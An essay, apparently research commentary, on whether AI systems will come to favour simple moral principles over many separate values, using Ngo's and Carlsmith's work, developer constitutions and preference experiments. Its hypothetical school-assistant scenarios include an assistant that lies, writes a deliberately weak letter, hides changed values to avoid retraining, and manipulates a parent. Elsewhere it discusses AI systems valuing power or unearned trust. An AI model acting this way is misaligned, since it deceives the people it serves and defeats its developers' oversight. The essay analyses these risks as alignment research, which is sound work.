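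Training can still produce simple values when the examples fit more than one set of values. If the developer had used only the seventeen cases in which Ruth and the welfare principle agree, both would match the data, and the bias towards simplicity might favour the welfare principle. Ngo describes a similar case, in which an AI learns to value acquiring resources and then trains in settings where money is the only resource. If "acquiring money" is simpler to represent, the broader value may disappear. He also suggests that once all but one of a system's values have merged, the remaining one will be disproportionately complex and may be lost.

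An assistant that reached the welfare principle in this way would have a simple morality but no preference for simplicity. The developer could test for the preference by adding the three missing cases. An assistant without it would treat keeping promises as a second principle. One with a strong preference would try to explain promise-keeping by its effect on welfare, or would treat the new judgments as mistakes.

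The commenter who thought the drive to systematize must itself be a value also argued that people mostly replace values with principles through explicit reasoning when they do moral philosophy, which has little to do with the blind process that shaped their brains. The commenter concluded that explanations based on gradient descent were "right out". This seems correct for the wish to have simple values, but it goes too far for simple values themselves, which gradient descent could produce directly.

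### How training could instill the preference

Language models first learn to predict human writing, including Sidgwick's and Ross's. Predicting both well requires some grasp of why Sidgwick wanted unity and why Ross didn't insist on it, so a model can learn to argue for either side without preferring one. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes two models, one built to argue from deontological principles and the other from utilitarian ones. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, cites a finding by Simmons that models adjust their moral justifications to suit the political identity the prompt suggests. Imitation would instill the preference only if the assistant's default character resembled Sidgwick, but most human writing about right and wrong is not by philosophers.

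Ngo suggests that rewards for clear explanations could also favour simplicity. If a developer rewards an assistant for accurately describing its intentions before each task, the assistant may learn to favour intentions it can describe and justify quickly. Further training may turn that habit of reasoning into a lasting feature of its values.

This would work better if the reviewers looked at more than one task at a time. "I promised" is as short as "it produces the most welfare" and easier for a reviewer to check. Over twenty tasks, the assistant could give four different brief reasons without losing any reward. It would gain from fewer principles only if it had to state its whole morality in advance, or if the reviewers kept asking why promises matter.

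A preference for simple principles might also be a habit carried over from mathematics and science, much as Dai suspected that people carry theirs over from their beliefs about the world. Developers now train many models on mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check. A general rule is more useful there than a list of cases, and a proof that fails in three cases out of twenty is invalid. A model might learn from this to look for general rules in every subject, including ethics. But it might learn to do so only where exceptions count as errors, and training rewarded Ruth's assistant for respecting the exceptions.

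The commenter who doubted gradient descent also proposed a more elaborate way that training could reward the search for unity itself. Early in training, a system has many separate habits, each rewarded in its own kind of situation. When it begins to plan, it has no concept of what the training is really rewarding, so it cannot aim at that directly. A drive to work out what its habits have in common, and to pursue that, would help it in unfamiliar situations, so training might reinforce the drive. With such a drive, Ruth's assistant would ask what purpose telling the truth, marking fairly and keeping promises share.

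The commenter still found this story plausible but "highly convoluted", and came to prefer a simpler one in which agents use broad goals only as shortcuts to their original values. The proposal also works only if training includes many situations that the old habits handle badly. If adding another habit or an exception would earn as much reward, searching for a common purpose has no advantage.

Finally, a developer could tell the assistant to have few principles. Models can learn to follow principles that first appear in a prompt. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) presents a training method for this and reports results for five models. Judges compared the trained models' answers, on principles left out of the training, with those of models that had the principles only in their system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). They preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5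 to 94.7 percent of comparisons, and in 66.8 to 86.9 percent when the other models were also prompted to reflect.

A model that follows whatever principles it is given could follow one principle in one prompt and twelve in the next, so giving it a single principle needn't change what it values. To instill a preference for simplicity, the developer would need to reward the model for choosing fewer principles when the choice was its own and meant giving up some of its judgments.

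### How training could weaken it

Gradient descent also has features that resist change. Ngo points out that each step alters the weights only slightly, so a network's values will usually shift slowly, and that values stored in earlier layers may be harder to change than those stored in later ones. Developers might also add safeguards against big shifts, because a model whose values changed abruptly would be unreliable. These are possible sources of what he calls conservatism. But slow change, like the simplicity bias, is a property of the training process, and a system whose values change slowly might still welcome simpler ones if offered them.

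Ngo also thinks AI systems may need simplicity less than people do. Human brains are limited in size and learn from limited data, whereas artificial networks can be much larger and train on much more data. On his view, early systems with general human-level abilities could match people in most areas while prioritizing simplicity less. If that is right, human moral philosophers are a poor guide to what training will produce.

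Developers' written standards might have a more direct effect. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new one, *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026). It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and Anthropic also uses it in training. Joe Carlsmith, one of its two lead authors, had earlier asked why an anti-realist would fit a simple curve to her intuitions.

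*Living constitutions* (2026) describes Anthropic's 2023 constitution as a set of short, precise rules drawn from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, Apple's terms of service and DeepMind's rules for a chatbot called Sparrow. In *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it moved away from a list of standalone principles because models need to understand why they should behave in certain ways. It wants Claude to use judgment in new situations and apply broad principles instead of following specific rules mechanically. It still sees advantages in specific rules and bright lines, for example that they can make a model more predictable.

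Preferring judgment to rules differs from preferring many principles to few, because a utilitarian can use judgment to apply her one principle and a tax collector can follow a thousand rules mechanically. Still, the new constitution looks closer to Ross than to Sidgwick. In the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany notes that the constitution ranks priorities, sets hard constraints, and lists both "strong" and "weak" duties. A model that learned from such a document would practise weighing several considerations. It would also learn from the hard constraints that some judgments should stand despite any argument from a general principle.

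The explanations could have the opposite effect. A model that learns the reason behind each rule also gets practice in tracing specific judgments back to more general ones, and it might keep tracing them back further than the document does. The same could happen with new teachers if Ruth always explained her reasons when training them. We would need experiments, not just a reading of the two constitutions, to tell whether Claude came to give simplicity more or less weight when Anthropic changed its approach.

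OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec a "formal framework for model behavior". According to Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026), it covers conflicting instructions, limits on what models may do, risky situations, sensitive topics, and default behaviour on matters such as honesty and style. One commentator, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, interpreted an earlier version from February 2025 as a five-level chain of command with specific rules for safety and performance. A chain of command determines whose instructions take priority, but not whether honesty outweighs loyalty when both come from the same level.

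Guo and Wolfe call the Model Spec a living document that changes partly because OpenAI finds new cases that need specifying. This resembles the reader's proposal to handle conflicts by writing exceptions. Each hard case can make the document more complicated, and a model trained on it may learn that adding a clause is the normal response. Both companies train their models on many principles, but Anthropic leaves more conflicts to judgment, while OpenAI tries to settle more of them in writing.

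The number of principles in a constitution also partly reflects its authors' preferences. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) compares aligning a model to reflective equilibrium. Data about which answers people prefer correspond to moral judgments, the constitution supplies the principles, and developers revise each to suit the other. The developers decide how much fit between the two to give up for simplicity, and the model could learn the outcome without learning their reasons for it.

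### Do models prefer simple hypotheses?

Experiments have come closer to measuring a preference for simple hypotheses than one for simple moral principles. Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave models puzzles about invented worlds. Each world had nested categories, like rats within rodents within mammals, but with made-up names such as "wumpus" so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew. The researchers hid some facts, described some observations, and asked for hypotheses that would explain the observations.

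Sun and Saparov scored each answer by how many observations its hypotheses helped to explain on average, compared with the simplest explanation. In their example, which uses real animals, the simplest explanation has three hypotheses, and each helps to explain three observations. A model might instead use separate hypotheses to say that rats are mammals and that squirrels are mammals, and add an unnecessary claim about cats. Its five hypotheses would then help to explain an average of two observations each, so it would score two thirds. A model that just repeated the observations as hypotheses would score one third, since each would explain only itself. Sun and Saparov found that models sometimes did this, and the teachers' twelve-entry list of moral judgments has the same fault.

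All seven models scored above 80 percent on the easiest puzzles, which had one hidden fact and a single level of categories. With several hidden facts and a second level, accuracy mostly fell below 50 percent. The strongest models tested, GPT-5.4 and o3, explained the observations almost perfectly in simpler puzzles but found the simplest explanation noticeably less often. Sun and Saparov also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on their puzzles, which improved its rate of finding the simplest answer by 11 percent on puzzles with the fewest category levels and by 1.5 percent on those with the most.

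These puzzles test whether a model can find simple hypotheses about the world, and they measure skill more than preference. A model may look for the simplest explanation and fail to find it. Low scores also don't mean that a model would reject the welfare principle, because once someone shows it the principle, it only has to decide how many judgments to give up.

### Coherent preferences

The best-known evidence about models' values comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who argue in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that language models have coherent value systems of their own. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, one of which might be a 10 percent fall in global poverty, and computed utilities from many such choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues found stronger and more coherent preferences in more capable models.

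The basic result has held up in newer models. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on outcomes concerning religion, animals, countries and policy. The researchers gave each outcome a utility based on some of a model's choices, then used the utilities to predict its other choices. The predictions were right 94.4 percent of the time on average, compared with about half the time for guessing, and never less than 88.9 percent for any model and subject.

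But this measures coherence. A ranking can be coherent without being simple, like the diner's ranking of twenty dishes, and the procedure gives every outcome its own number. Researchers could use the same data to test for simplicity by replacing the separate numbers with a short formula, for example one based only on how many people benefit, and checking how much accuracy they lost. A small loss would mean that the model's preferences were simple, but not that the model had a preference for simple principles.

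Critics have mostly asked whether the preferences affect what models do. *AI Revealed Preferences* objects that Mazeika and colleagues studied stated preferences, and cites other work that looked at models' choices and found only moderate coherence. It also reports that Zhou and Ackerman tried to use models' preferences to make the models work harder and found no reliable effect. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), preferences estimated from models' choices under uncertainty described the models' later actions much better than stated preferences did. A model's stated preference for simple principles may therefore have no effect on how it judges cases.

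Coherence can also depend on what researchers ask for. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. Someone who would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock should pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. The models' figures departed from this pattern so much that no single utility function could summarize them. Those judgments were about other people's preferences, not the models' own values, but they suggest that a model can order pairs sensibly and still be unreliable about amounts, which researchers need in order to measure how much weight a model gives to simplicity.

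*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tests the coherence of moral principles, using seven principles and a military decision in which every choice violates one of them. Seven principles form 21 pairs, and there are 2²¹, or 2,097,152, ways to pick a winner in each. Only 5,040 of these, about one in 416, contain no circles (such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A), so a model would be unlikely to pass by luck. But a model that passed would have a coherent morality made up of seven principles and a ranking, which is more complicated than Ross's unranked list of duties.

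### Kinds of reasons

A model that mostly gave utilitarian reasons might seem to prefer simple principles. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) gave models 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car has to hit one of two groups. They sorted the models' reasons into eight consequentialist and eight deontological types, then subtracted the deontological share from the consequentialist share to get a score from −1 (all deontological) to 1 (all consequentialist).

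Models averaged 0.23 when they decided first and explained afterwards, and 0.05, close to an even split, when they reasoned first. They also chose to save the larger group more often when they reasoned first. So the reasons a model gives depend partly on whether they come before or after its decision. Every model gave more deontological reasons when the two groups were the same size and more consequentialist ones when the sizes differed, and this contrast was greater in more capable models.

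The score measures which type of reason a model gives, not how many basic principles it has. There are eight consequentialist types, including saving the most lives, the most years of life, the people with the most dependents, and those who have contributed most in the past. A model that cited all eight would score 1 even though its morality was rather complicated, while one that always said "pick randomly" would score −1 with a very simple morality. If anything, the shift from one kind of reason to another suggests that capable models use several considerations, although a single principle could also give different reasons in different cases.

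In one comparison, Samway and colleagues matched six reasoning models, which developers train to think at length before answering, with similar ordinary models. Five of the six gave more consequentialist reasons than their partners, and the average difference was about 0.16. We would expect this if practice at mathematics and other technical problems made models look for a single quantity to maximize. But six pairs is a small sample, some pairs differed in other ways, and better arithmetic alone might make a model pay more attention to the number of lives.

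They also compared four models at two stages of training. Developers first trained the models on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one was preferred to the other. The second stage made the three larger models less consequentialist, by 0.05 to 0.15, and the smallest slightly more so. Later training can therefore change the kind of reasons a model gives, and might also change how much weight it gives to simplicity.

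### Conflicts inside the developers' documents

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases in which a developer's principles conflict. They started from 3,307 values that Claude had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had models write requests that set the values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models answered each request. One of them, Claude 4 Opus, also wrote the 0-to-6 scale for scoring how far each answer favoured either value.

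The twelve models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 scenarios. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility; Gemini models, emotional depth; and OpenAI's models and Grok, efficiency. Three models then judged whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's Model Spec. The judges faulted all five in 0.7 percent of the scenarios where the five gave similar answers and in 9.7 percent of those where the answers differed most. Zhang and colleagues read many of these latter cases and found principles in the Model Spec that contradicted each other or were open to several interpretations. The judges agreed only moderately about what the Model Spec required.

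Zhang and colleagues measured which value wins and where a document leaves gaps. Ngo expected such gaps to push agents towards simpler values, but a model could instead fill one in any of the ways his readers suggested, such as by adding an exception. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities because it recorded only what the models did, which would be the same in each case.

The long list of values that Claude expresses is also consistent with a simple morality. *Values in the Wild* (2025) sorts the values Claude expressed in conversation into practical (31.4 percent), epistemic, or knowledge-related (22.2), social (21.4), protective (13.9) and personal (11.1). A utilitarian who took Mill's advice and followed dozens of everyday rules would also talk about clarity, privacy and kindness, so the same method would produce a long list of values for her too.

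### Models that revise themselves

A search for experiments on moral revision found several from 2026, but none directly measured the preference for simple moral principles. In the closest, *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), six models rewrote their own prompts over many rounds, with nine runs per model. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model. No model developed a value aimed at deception, manipulation, power or harm.

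The models could have reduced everything to one value, but these three kept recurring side by side. That is weak evidence against a strong preference for simplicity, because nobody asked the models to give up any judgments, and a model might list three values while treating two as means to the third. Clarity also doesn't require few principles, since a tax code can be long and clear. The study measures which values models state, and it warns that stable statements don't guarantee stable behaviour. In some runs, GPT-4o kept using the same words for values through more than 100 rounds while making changes that a judge couldn't tell apart.

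*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether reflection brings a model's actions closer to its own moral judgments. In some runs, a model thought about what was morally at stake before it acted, and in others it first did a task of the same length that had nothing to do with morality. After moral reflection, Llama-3.1 made the choice it judged wrong about 30 percent as often as after the other task. For OLMo-3 the figure was about 72 percent, though it usually ran out of space before it had finished thinking. In these runs, reflection made the models act more often on judgments they already had. An assistant that reflected in this way would keep Ruth's promise more reliably, but might never ask whether the promise followed from anything more general.

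Reflection can also make models easier to sway. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that learning from moral arguments the models themselves had rewarded made them more decisive but also more pliable. A pliable model that drops a judgment after reading a utilitarian principle may just be agreeing with the last thing it read.

### A direct test

To measure the preference, researchers would have to make a model choose between a principle and its own judgment. They could first ask it about several hundred cases, each many times in different words, and keep the cases on which its verdict hardly changes. Then they would show it a principle that agrees with most of those verdicts but conflicts with one, and ask how it would revise its view. It might drop that verdict, add an exception to the principle, keep both despite the conflict, or reject the principle.

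The model's self-report isn't enough, so the researchers should also give it new cases of the same kind, in the same conversation, without mentioning the principle. If the model reports that it has dropped its judgment about promises but still advises Ruth to spend the evening with her friend, little has changed except its description of its values.

Researchers could estimate the weight a model puts on simplicity itself by varying the number of conflicts. Suppose a model starts with four principles that fit all its judgments, and researchers offer it a single principle to replace them. Switching removes three principles, so by the four teachers' scoring it is worthwhile if the number of lost judgments is less than three times the weight. A model that switches when it would lose three judgments, but not when it would lose six, has a weight between 1 and 2. Clara, the teacher with a weight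 of 1.5, would make the same choices.

Researchers also need to check that the model changes its judgments because the principle is simple. They could test it with a longer set of principles that conflicts with the same judgments. Suppose the model drops its judgment in 40 of 100 conflicts when given the single principle, and in 35 when given the longer set. It would then mostly be deferring to whatever it is given. If it dropped only 5 when given the longer set, simplicity would explain most of the changes made under the single principle.

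A model might also prefer the simpler principle because it treats simplicity as evidence of moral truth. Researchers could test this by telling it that the conflicting judgments are unusually reliable, for example because careful people from many backgrounds share them. A model that treats simplicity as evidence should then return to its judgments more readily than one that prefers simple principles for their own sake. Giving the same models Sun and Saparov's puzzles would show whether those that favour simple hypotheses also favour simple moral principles.

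Researchers would learn most from the test by repeating it at different stages of training, because each way of instilling the preference should produce a different pattern across the stages. Developers of some open models, such as OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, release copies from several stages, and Samway and colleagues used such copies for their comparison.

| Possible source of the preference | What the test should find |
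|---|---|
| Imitating philosophers | Present before assistant training; stronger when the prompt reads like philosophy |
| Reward for intentions that are easy to explain | Grows after training that scores the model's explanations |
| Habits from mathematics and science | Grows after training on technical problems, without any moral examples |
| Direct instruction | Appears with the instruction; may vanish when someone removes it from the prompt |

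Such a test can be inexpensive. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) used 3,000 requests to compare quick and extended reasoning in five leading models, and estimates that repeating the experiment would take about an hour and cost about $30. Testing five models on 100 conflicts, with six prompts each, would take the same number of requests. Testing several stages of training would cost more, mainly because researchers would have to run the open models themselves.

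The six prompts should include one that asks for consistency, one that asks for simplicity, one that asks the model to respect its first reactions, and one that asks for none of these. They should also vary whether the model sees the principle or the case first, since two people who give simplicity the same weight can reach different theories if they see these in a different order. If a model gave up three judgments under one prompt and none under another, its weight on simplicity would depend on the prompt, and researchers would have to report a range instead of a single weight.

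## What should we expect when an AI system reflects on its values?

Suppose two companies train assistants for schools. The first company's training documents list many separate considerations, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's do. The second company rewards its assistant for deriving every answer from as few principles as possible. Each company makes a small model and a much more capable one, and researchers measure how much weight each model gives to simplicity.

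If rationality requires a particular weight on simplicity, and more capable systems are better at recognising what rationality requires, the two capable models should be closer together than the two small ones. If the weight is contingent, they could stay as far apart as their training left them. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Models | First company | Second company |
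|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Capable, if rationality requires about 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Capable, if the weight is contingent | 0.3 | 1.4 |

Real results would be harder to interpret. The capable models might agree only because both learned from the same human writing, so agreement would mean more if their training had little in common. They might also disagree because one of them reasons badly about its values, even if it is excellent at mathematics. If rationality only sets a minimum weight, such as the 1/9 that rules out the teachers' twelve-entry list, then 0.3 and 1.4 are both allowed, and the models could differ forever without either making a mistake.

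The AI safety researcher known as davidad thinks that something like convergence has already begun. In *Dialogue*, he proposes that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, leading models went from merely mirroring human values to grasping what it means to be good. He calls goodness a natural abstraction, which is roughly a concept that very different minds would form because the way the world is organised makes it useful. But even if he is right, a natural abstraction needn't have a short definition. Most people who live among cats form the concept of a cat, yet nobody can write a simple rule that separates cats from all other animals. Capable models could all agree about goodness and still find that it contains as many separate duties as Ross thought.

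If the weight an AI system gives to simplicity is contingent, forecasters need to know what that weight is at the start and what could change it, such as further training, an instruction or a persuasive argument. The values the system ends up with can also depend on the order in which it encounters rival moral theories, even if that weight stays the same, and on its view of what its trained dispositions are.

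### One assistant, four outcomes

Suppose training has given the assistant at Ruth's school three values: honesty, helpfulness and avoiding harm. It has thirty firm judgments about what to do. The three values fit all thirty, while the single principle "do whatever leaves people best off" fits twenty-eight.

In one exception, a father asks whether his daughter's poem nearly won the school prize. It didn't, and he would never find out if the assistant lied to comfort him, but the assistant judges that it should tell him the truth. In the other, a mother wants help with a letter asking the school to move her son to another class. The assistant thinks he would do slightly better where he is. It judges that it should tell her so and then, if she still wants the letter, write the best one it can.

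Switching to the single principle would remove two principles but give up two judgments, so the switch is worthwhile under the four teachers' scoring if the assistant's weight on simplicity is above 1. Here, a high weight is 1.5 and a low weight is 0.2.

The assistant may treat its trained dispositions as final, meaning that they are what it cares about and nothing outside them could show they are mistaken. It could still change them, for example because it also cares about simplicity. Or it may treat them as evidence of something else, such as what its developers meant, in which case some of them could be errors, just as a pupil's notes on a lesson can contain mistakes.

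**High weight, dispositions final.** The assistant adopts the single principle. It tells the father that the poem came close, and writes the mother a deliberately weak letter. Its other twenty-eight judgments stay the same, so its developers may not notice the change. If a developer notices and explains that they wanted it to tell the truth, the assistant learns what the developer wanted but gets no reason to value honesty for its own sake. It may also expect that retraining would leave people worse off, which would give it a reason to hide what it now values.

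Ngo describes a shift of this kind in *Value systematization*. A system can keep behaving well while good behaviour changes from something it values into a means to something else. He says an unfamiliar situation might trigger the change, and compares this to a politician who thinks seriously about what he wants to do with power only after winning the election. If so, tests before release could find nothing because the change would not have happened yet.

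**High weight, dispositions as evidence.** Now the assistant looks for the fewest intentions that would explain its thirty judgments. Perhaps its developers only wanted it to leave people best off, and the two exceptions come from mistakes by the reviewers who scored its answers. If it thinks reviewers are wrong one time in ten, each exception counts against this explanation by 9 to 1, and the two together by 81 to 1. But suppose it also considers an explanation ten times as likely for each principle the explanation omits. The single intention omits two, which favors it by 100 to 1. That puts it slightly ahead, so the assistant lies to the father.

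This time a conversation can correct the assistant. Suppose a developer says they did want the father to hear the truth, and the assistant thinks such statements are wrong one time in a hundred. The odds change from slightly in favor of the single intention to about 80 to 1 against it, and the assistant goes back to valuing honesty.

**Low weight, dispositions as evidence.** The assistant keeps its three values, tells the father the truth, writes the mother a good letter, and asks its developers about cases it finds unclear. It is worse at spotting errors in its training. Suppose the reviewers enjoyed flattery and so taught it to praise every lesson plan a teacher sends. An assistant that preferred simple explanations might notice that this fits badly with honesty and suspect a mistake. This one assumes, until someone tells it otherwise, that flattery is a fourth thing its developers wanted.

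If the assistant gives simplicity little weight and values its dispositions for their own sake, it again tells the truth and writes the letter, but it also flatters the teachers. When a developer says that the flattery was an accident of training, the assistant takes this as a proposal to remove something it values. It may give in because it also values being helpful, but the developer's explanation gives it no other reason to.

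In the two cases where the assistant treats its dispositions as evidence, the weight it gives simplicity is partly a belief about its developers, and that belief can be wrong. A company that wrote a long document about many considerations probably had more than one intention, so an assistant that has read the document shouldn't consider a single intention a hundred times as likely as several.

It also matters what the assistant thinks its dispositions are evidence of. If it thinks they are evidence of moral truth, its developers can't settle a question about its values by explaining what they meant, because they could be wrong about morality too. If the assistant also gives simplicity a high weight, it might dismiss their correction as one more error because it conflicts with a simple principle.

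### How far Ngo expects AI systems to go

In forecasts published in 2023, Ngo wrote that AI systems might well systematize their values much less than people do, partly because large networks with plenty of data have less need for simplicity. He also expected them to be more conservative than people about their existing values.

The argument about size shows that a large system could keep many values, but not that it would. Ruth and Sidgwick could each have kept four. Ngo also expected developers to add further ways of pushing models toward simplicity, because simpler beliefs and skills carry over better to new tasks. This might affect a model's values even if its developers were only trying to make it better at physics.

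Ngo was more doubtful about extremely simple goals. Yudkowsky has long warned that an AI might come to want to fill the universe with some tiny molecular shape, now called a squiggle (the older example was a paperclip). Ngo describes this as systematization taken to an extreme and gives two reasons to doubt it. First, a system that started with values related to its training tasks would find squiggles alien, so even a human degree of conservatism should make it hesitate. Second, squiggles may not be especially simple given the concepts the system already uses, because Ngo expects even superintelligent systems to think in terms of large things as well as small ones. The assistant at Ruth's school uses the concepts of a pupil and of doing well hundreds of times a day, so it could easily specify "pupils do well", but it would have to describe a molecule atom by atom.

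The first reason depends on what the system compares each revision with. Suppose the assistant starts with thirty judgments and refuses any revision that would give up more than two of those it held the day before. After ten revisions it could have lost twenty of the original thirty. Conservatism protects the original values over a long period of reflection only if the system keeps comparing revisions with those values, as Beisbart and colleagues' model does.

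The second reason makes squiggles less likely, but it doesn't make the alternatives safe. Ngo gives "maximizing intelligence" and "maximizing power" as examples of concepts that would be simple for a superintelligence, and says that "maximizing human flourishing" might not be far behind. A system that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources could treat all three as instances of gaining power over the world, and would give up very little by doing so.

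A system might also come to value the reward signal from its training. Ngo thinks this goal would be simple during training but hard to define afterwards, when nothing is scoring the system. He therefore expects further systematizing to move the system toward values that apply in more situations.

By February 2026, Ngo was recommending a more pluralist target. His post *Aligning to Virtues* proposes that developers aim for virtues such as integrity, honor, kindness and dutifulness, along with practice in balancing them. He argues that an AI pursuing a fixed set of outcomes has an incentive to gain power, which brings it into conflict with people who want other outcomes or don't trust it. He also thinks a consequentialist can talk itself into a white lie, as happened with the father and the poem, far more easily than someone firmly committed to honesty can.

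This is advice about what to build, and the post doesn't revise his 2023 forecast. The advice also leaves room for some systematizing, because the virtue of honesty is broader than a rule against lying. Someone who follows the rule might still mislead people with true statements, while someone with the virtue tries to make sure they understand her correctly. She can have this virtue without reducing kindness to honesty or honesty to kindness. The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, which also argues for giving AI systems this kind of character, says that caring about honesty means promoting it honestly, so an assistant that cared about honesty in this way wouldn't tell one lie to prevent ten others.

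One reader asked to whom the AI would be kind and to what it would owe its duty. Another thought that people agree on the names of virtues but disagree enormously about how to apply them. Ngo's 2023 post strengthens these objections, because he argued there that agents simplify partly to settle questions their values leave open, and a virtuous AI would have many such questions. Ngo himself thinks the main drawback is instead that virtues give a system more leeway, which makes it harder for developers to tell whether their training has worked.

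### Extending concepts the way people do

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), Carlsmith argued that an AI's safety depends partly on how it handles such open questions. He works at Anthropic but says he speaks only for himself. Philosophers spend much of their time working out how a concept applies to unfamiliar cases. An AI that acts in a changed world will constantly have to do this with concepts like honesty and harm, often when no human can do it instead.

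He thinks some of these cases may have no objectively correct answer, but people may still care a great deal how an AI extends the concept. One of his examples is whether scientists may use pigs in medical experiments. Different ways of refining the same moral outlook could give different answers, and people might want an AI to use their way simply because it is theirs. Their way may be complicated, and they may not be able to describe it. He concludes that teaching ethics to an AI could be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it physics.

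Any such way of reasoning includes a standard for how much fit to give up for simplicity. In a footnote, Carlsmith suggests that philosophers may have imported their emphasis on simplicity from subjects with more objective answers, much as Dai suspected. If so, an AI could reason flawlessly and still reach conclusions that most people would reject, because it gives simplicity more or less weight than they do.

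He separates the ability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the ability, since they will understand human reasoning better than people do. But the assistant could correctly predict that Ruth would object to the lie about the poem, and still tell it. The same distinction applies to the *AI philosophy competition*, organised by Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley, which is accepting essays until 31 October 2026 and whose judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. The winning essays may show how well AI systems can argue, but a system that writes a brilliant defence of Ross won't necessarily reason like him about its own values.

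Carlsmith's main example of where the disposition could matter enormously is manipulation. Suppose a mother asks the assistant whether her son should repeat a year. A very capable assistant might know that she will say yes if it mentions his reading first, and no if it mentions his friends first. Asking her how to put the question doesn't avoid the problem, because the way it asks could decide that answer too. In other cases a person may be unable to understand the situation, or there may be no time to ask.

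A strong preference for simplicity could do harm here. If the assistant decided that manipulation is any influence that leaves people worse off, it could steer the mother however it liked for her son's sake. If it decided that manipulation is any influence on her decision, it couldn't answer her at all. Most people would reject both definitions and want one that depends partly on whether she would mind if she knew how the assistant had chosen its words.

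Carlsmith doesn't claim that an AI has to share every human concept exactly. An AI needs no subtle philosophy to see that killing people, escaping its developers' control and lying about its motives are plainly unwanted. If its concept of honesty differed slightly from the human one, and it extended that concept in a slightly different way, it could still reach the right answer wherever the answer matters. But he adds that a system that begins with a commitment to honesty might decide on reflection that honesty is misguided or outweighed, and start deceiving people. The assistant with a high weight and final dispositions did this.

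His term "human-like" also doesn't specify how much weight to give simplicity. Sidgwick and Ross were both human, and Carlsmith accepts that different people might extend the same values differently even after reflection. He compares asking whose philosophy an AI should use to asking whose goals it should serve, and he deliberately answers neither question. A developer who follows his advice still has to choose between Sidgwick and Ross or find a reason not to choose.

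### Could tests in other subjects find the right weight?

A writer called Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, is more hopeful than Carlsmith that AI systems could find answers that are simply correct. The writer puts the odds at about 60 percent that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The post doesn't reply to Carlsmith, who stresses that ethics may depend on human habits of thought. It emphasises instead that people already know many things they can't check, such as that no leprechaun appeared in the bedroom two minutes ago and then vanished.

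Evolution gave people a general ability to reason, the argument continues, and philosophical knowledge followed even though evolution didn't select for it. Developers might likewise get a good philosopher as a by-product of building a superintelligence. If knowing moral truths includes knowing how simple they are, this implies that capable systems will come to agree about that simplicity, whatever their training. But Bentham's Bulldog admits that careful reasoning might only make a system's beliefs more coherent, in which case a system that started with mistaken beliefs could keep them.

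The post's preferred plan, which comes from Carl Shulman, would test how much weight simplicity should get. Developers would build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways, including in how much they value simplicity compared with matching the data. The developers would see which system does best on questions with checkable answers, in subjects like mathematics, physics and forecasting, and then trust its answers to the questions nobody can check.

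This would give the weight a source outside anyone's taste, which the four teachers lacked. But different weights may work best for different subjects. A system that strongly prefers simple rules might predict the orbits of planets very well, but it would predict the past tense of English verbs less well than a system that allows for "went", "bought" and more than a hundred other exceptions. Developers would then have to decide whether ethics is more like astronomy or more like English, and they couldn't settle that by testing the system on either subject. Bentham's Bulldog raises a version of this worry, and also notes that getting morality right may depend on starting with the right intuitions, which no method of reasoning supplies.

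Another of the post's suggestions is to trust different systems where their answers agree. That is sensible, and it would probably settle many practical questions. But systems that give simplicity different weights will tend to disagree when a simple principle conflicts with a firm judgment, so this approach would not settle the case of the father and his daughter's poem.

If there is no moral truth, it is unclear what the tests would measure. Bentham's Bulldog considers the view that moral facts are facts about what people would value under ideal conditions, and says that AI systems could discover these more easily, because what someone would want in a given situation can be checked. But what Ruth would value under ideal conditions depends on how much weight the idealized Ruth gives to simplicity while she reflects, and the AI would have to settle that before it had anything to check.

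### Is a low weight safe, or a high weight dangerous?

An AI system that gives little weight to simplicity would keep its bad values as well as its good ones, so avoiding simple, sweeping goals would not be enough to make it safe. Ngo expected early systems to pick up some values that their developers never wanted, such as appearing trustworthy when they haven't earned it or stockpiling resources for themselves, because reviewers would sometimes reward these by mistake. An assistant that cared little about simplicity would keep these values alongside its honesty. He thought they would mostly show up in minor cases at first, since serious misbehaviour would conflict with many of the system's other values.

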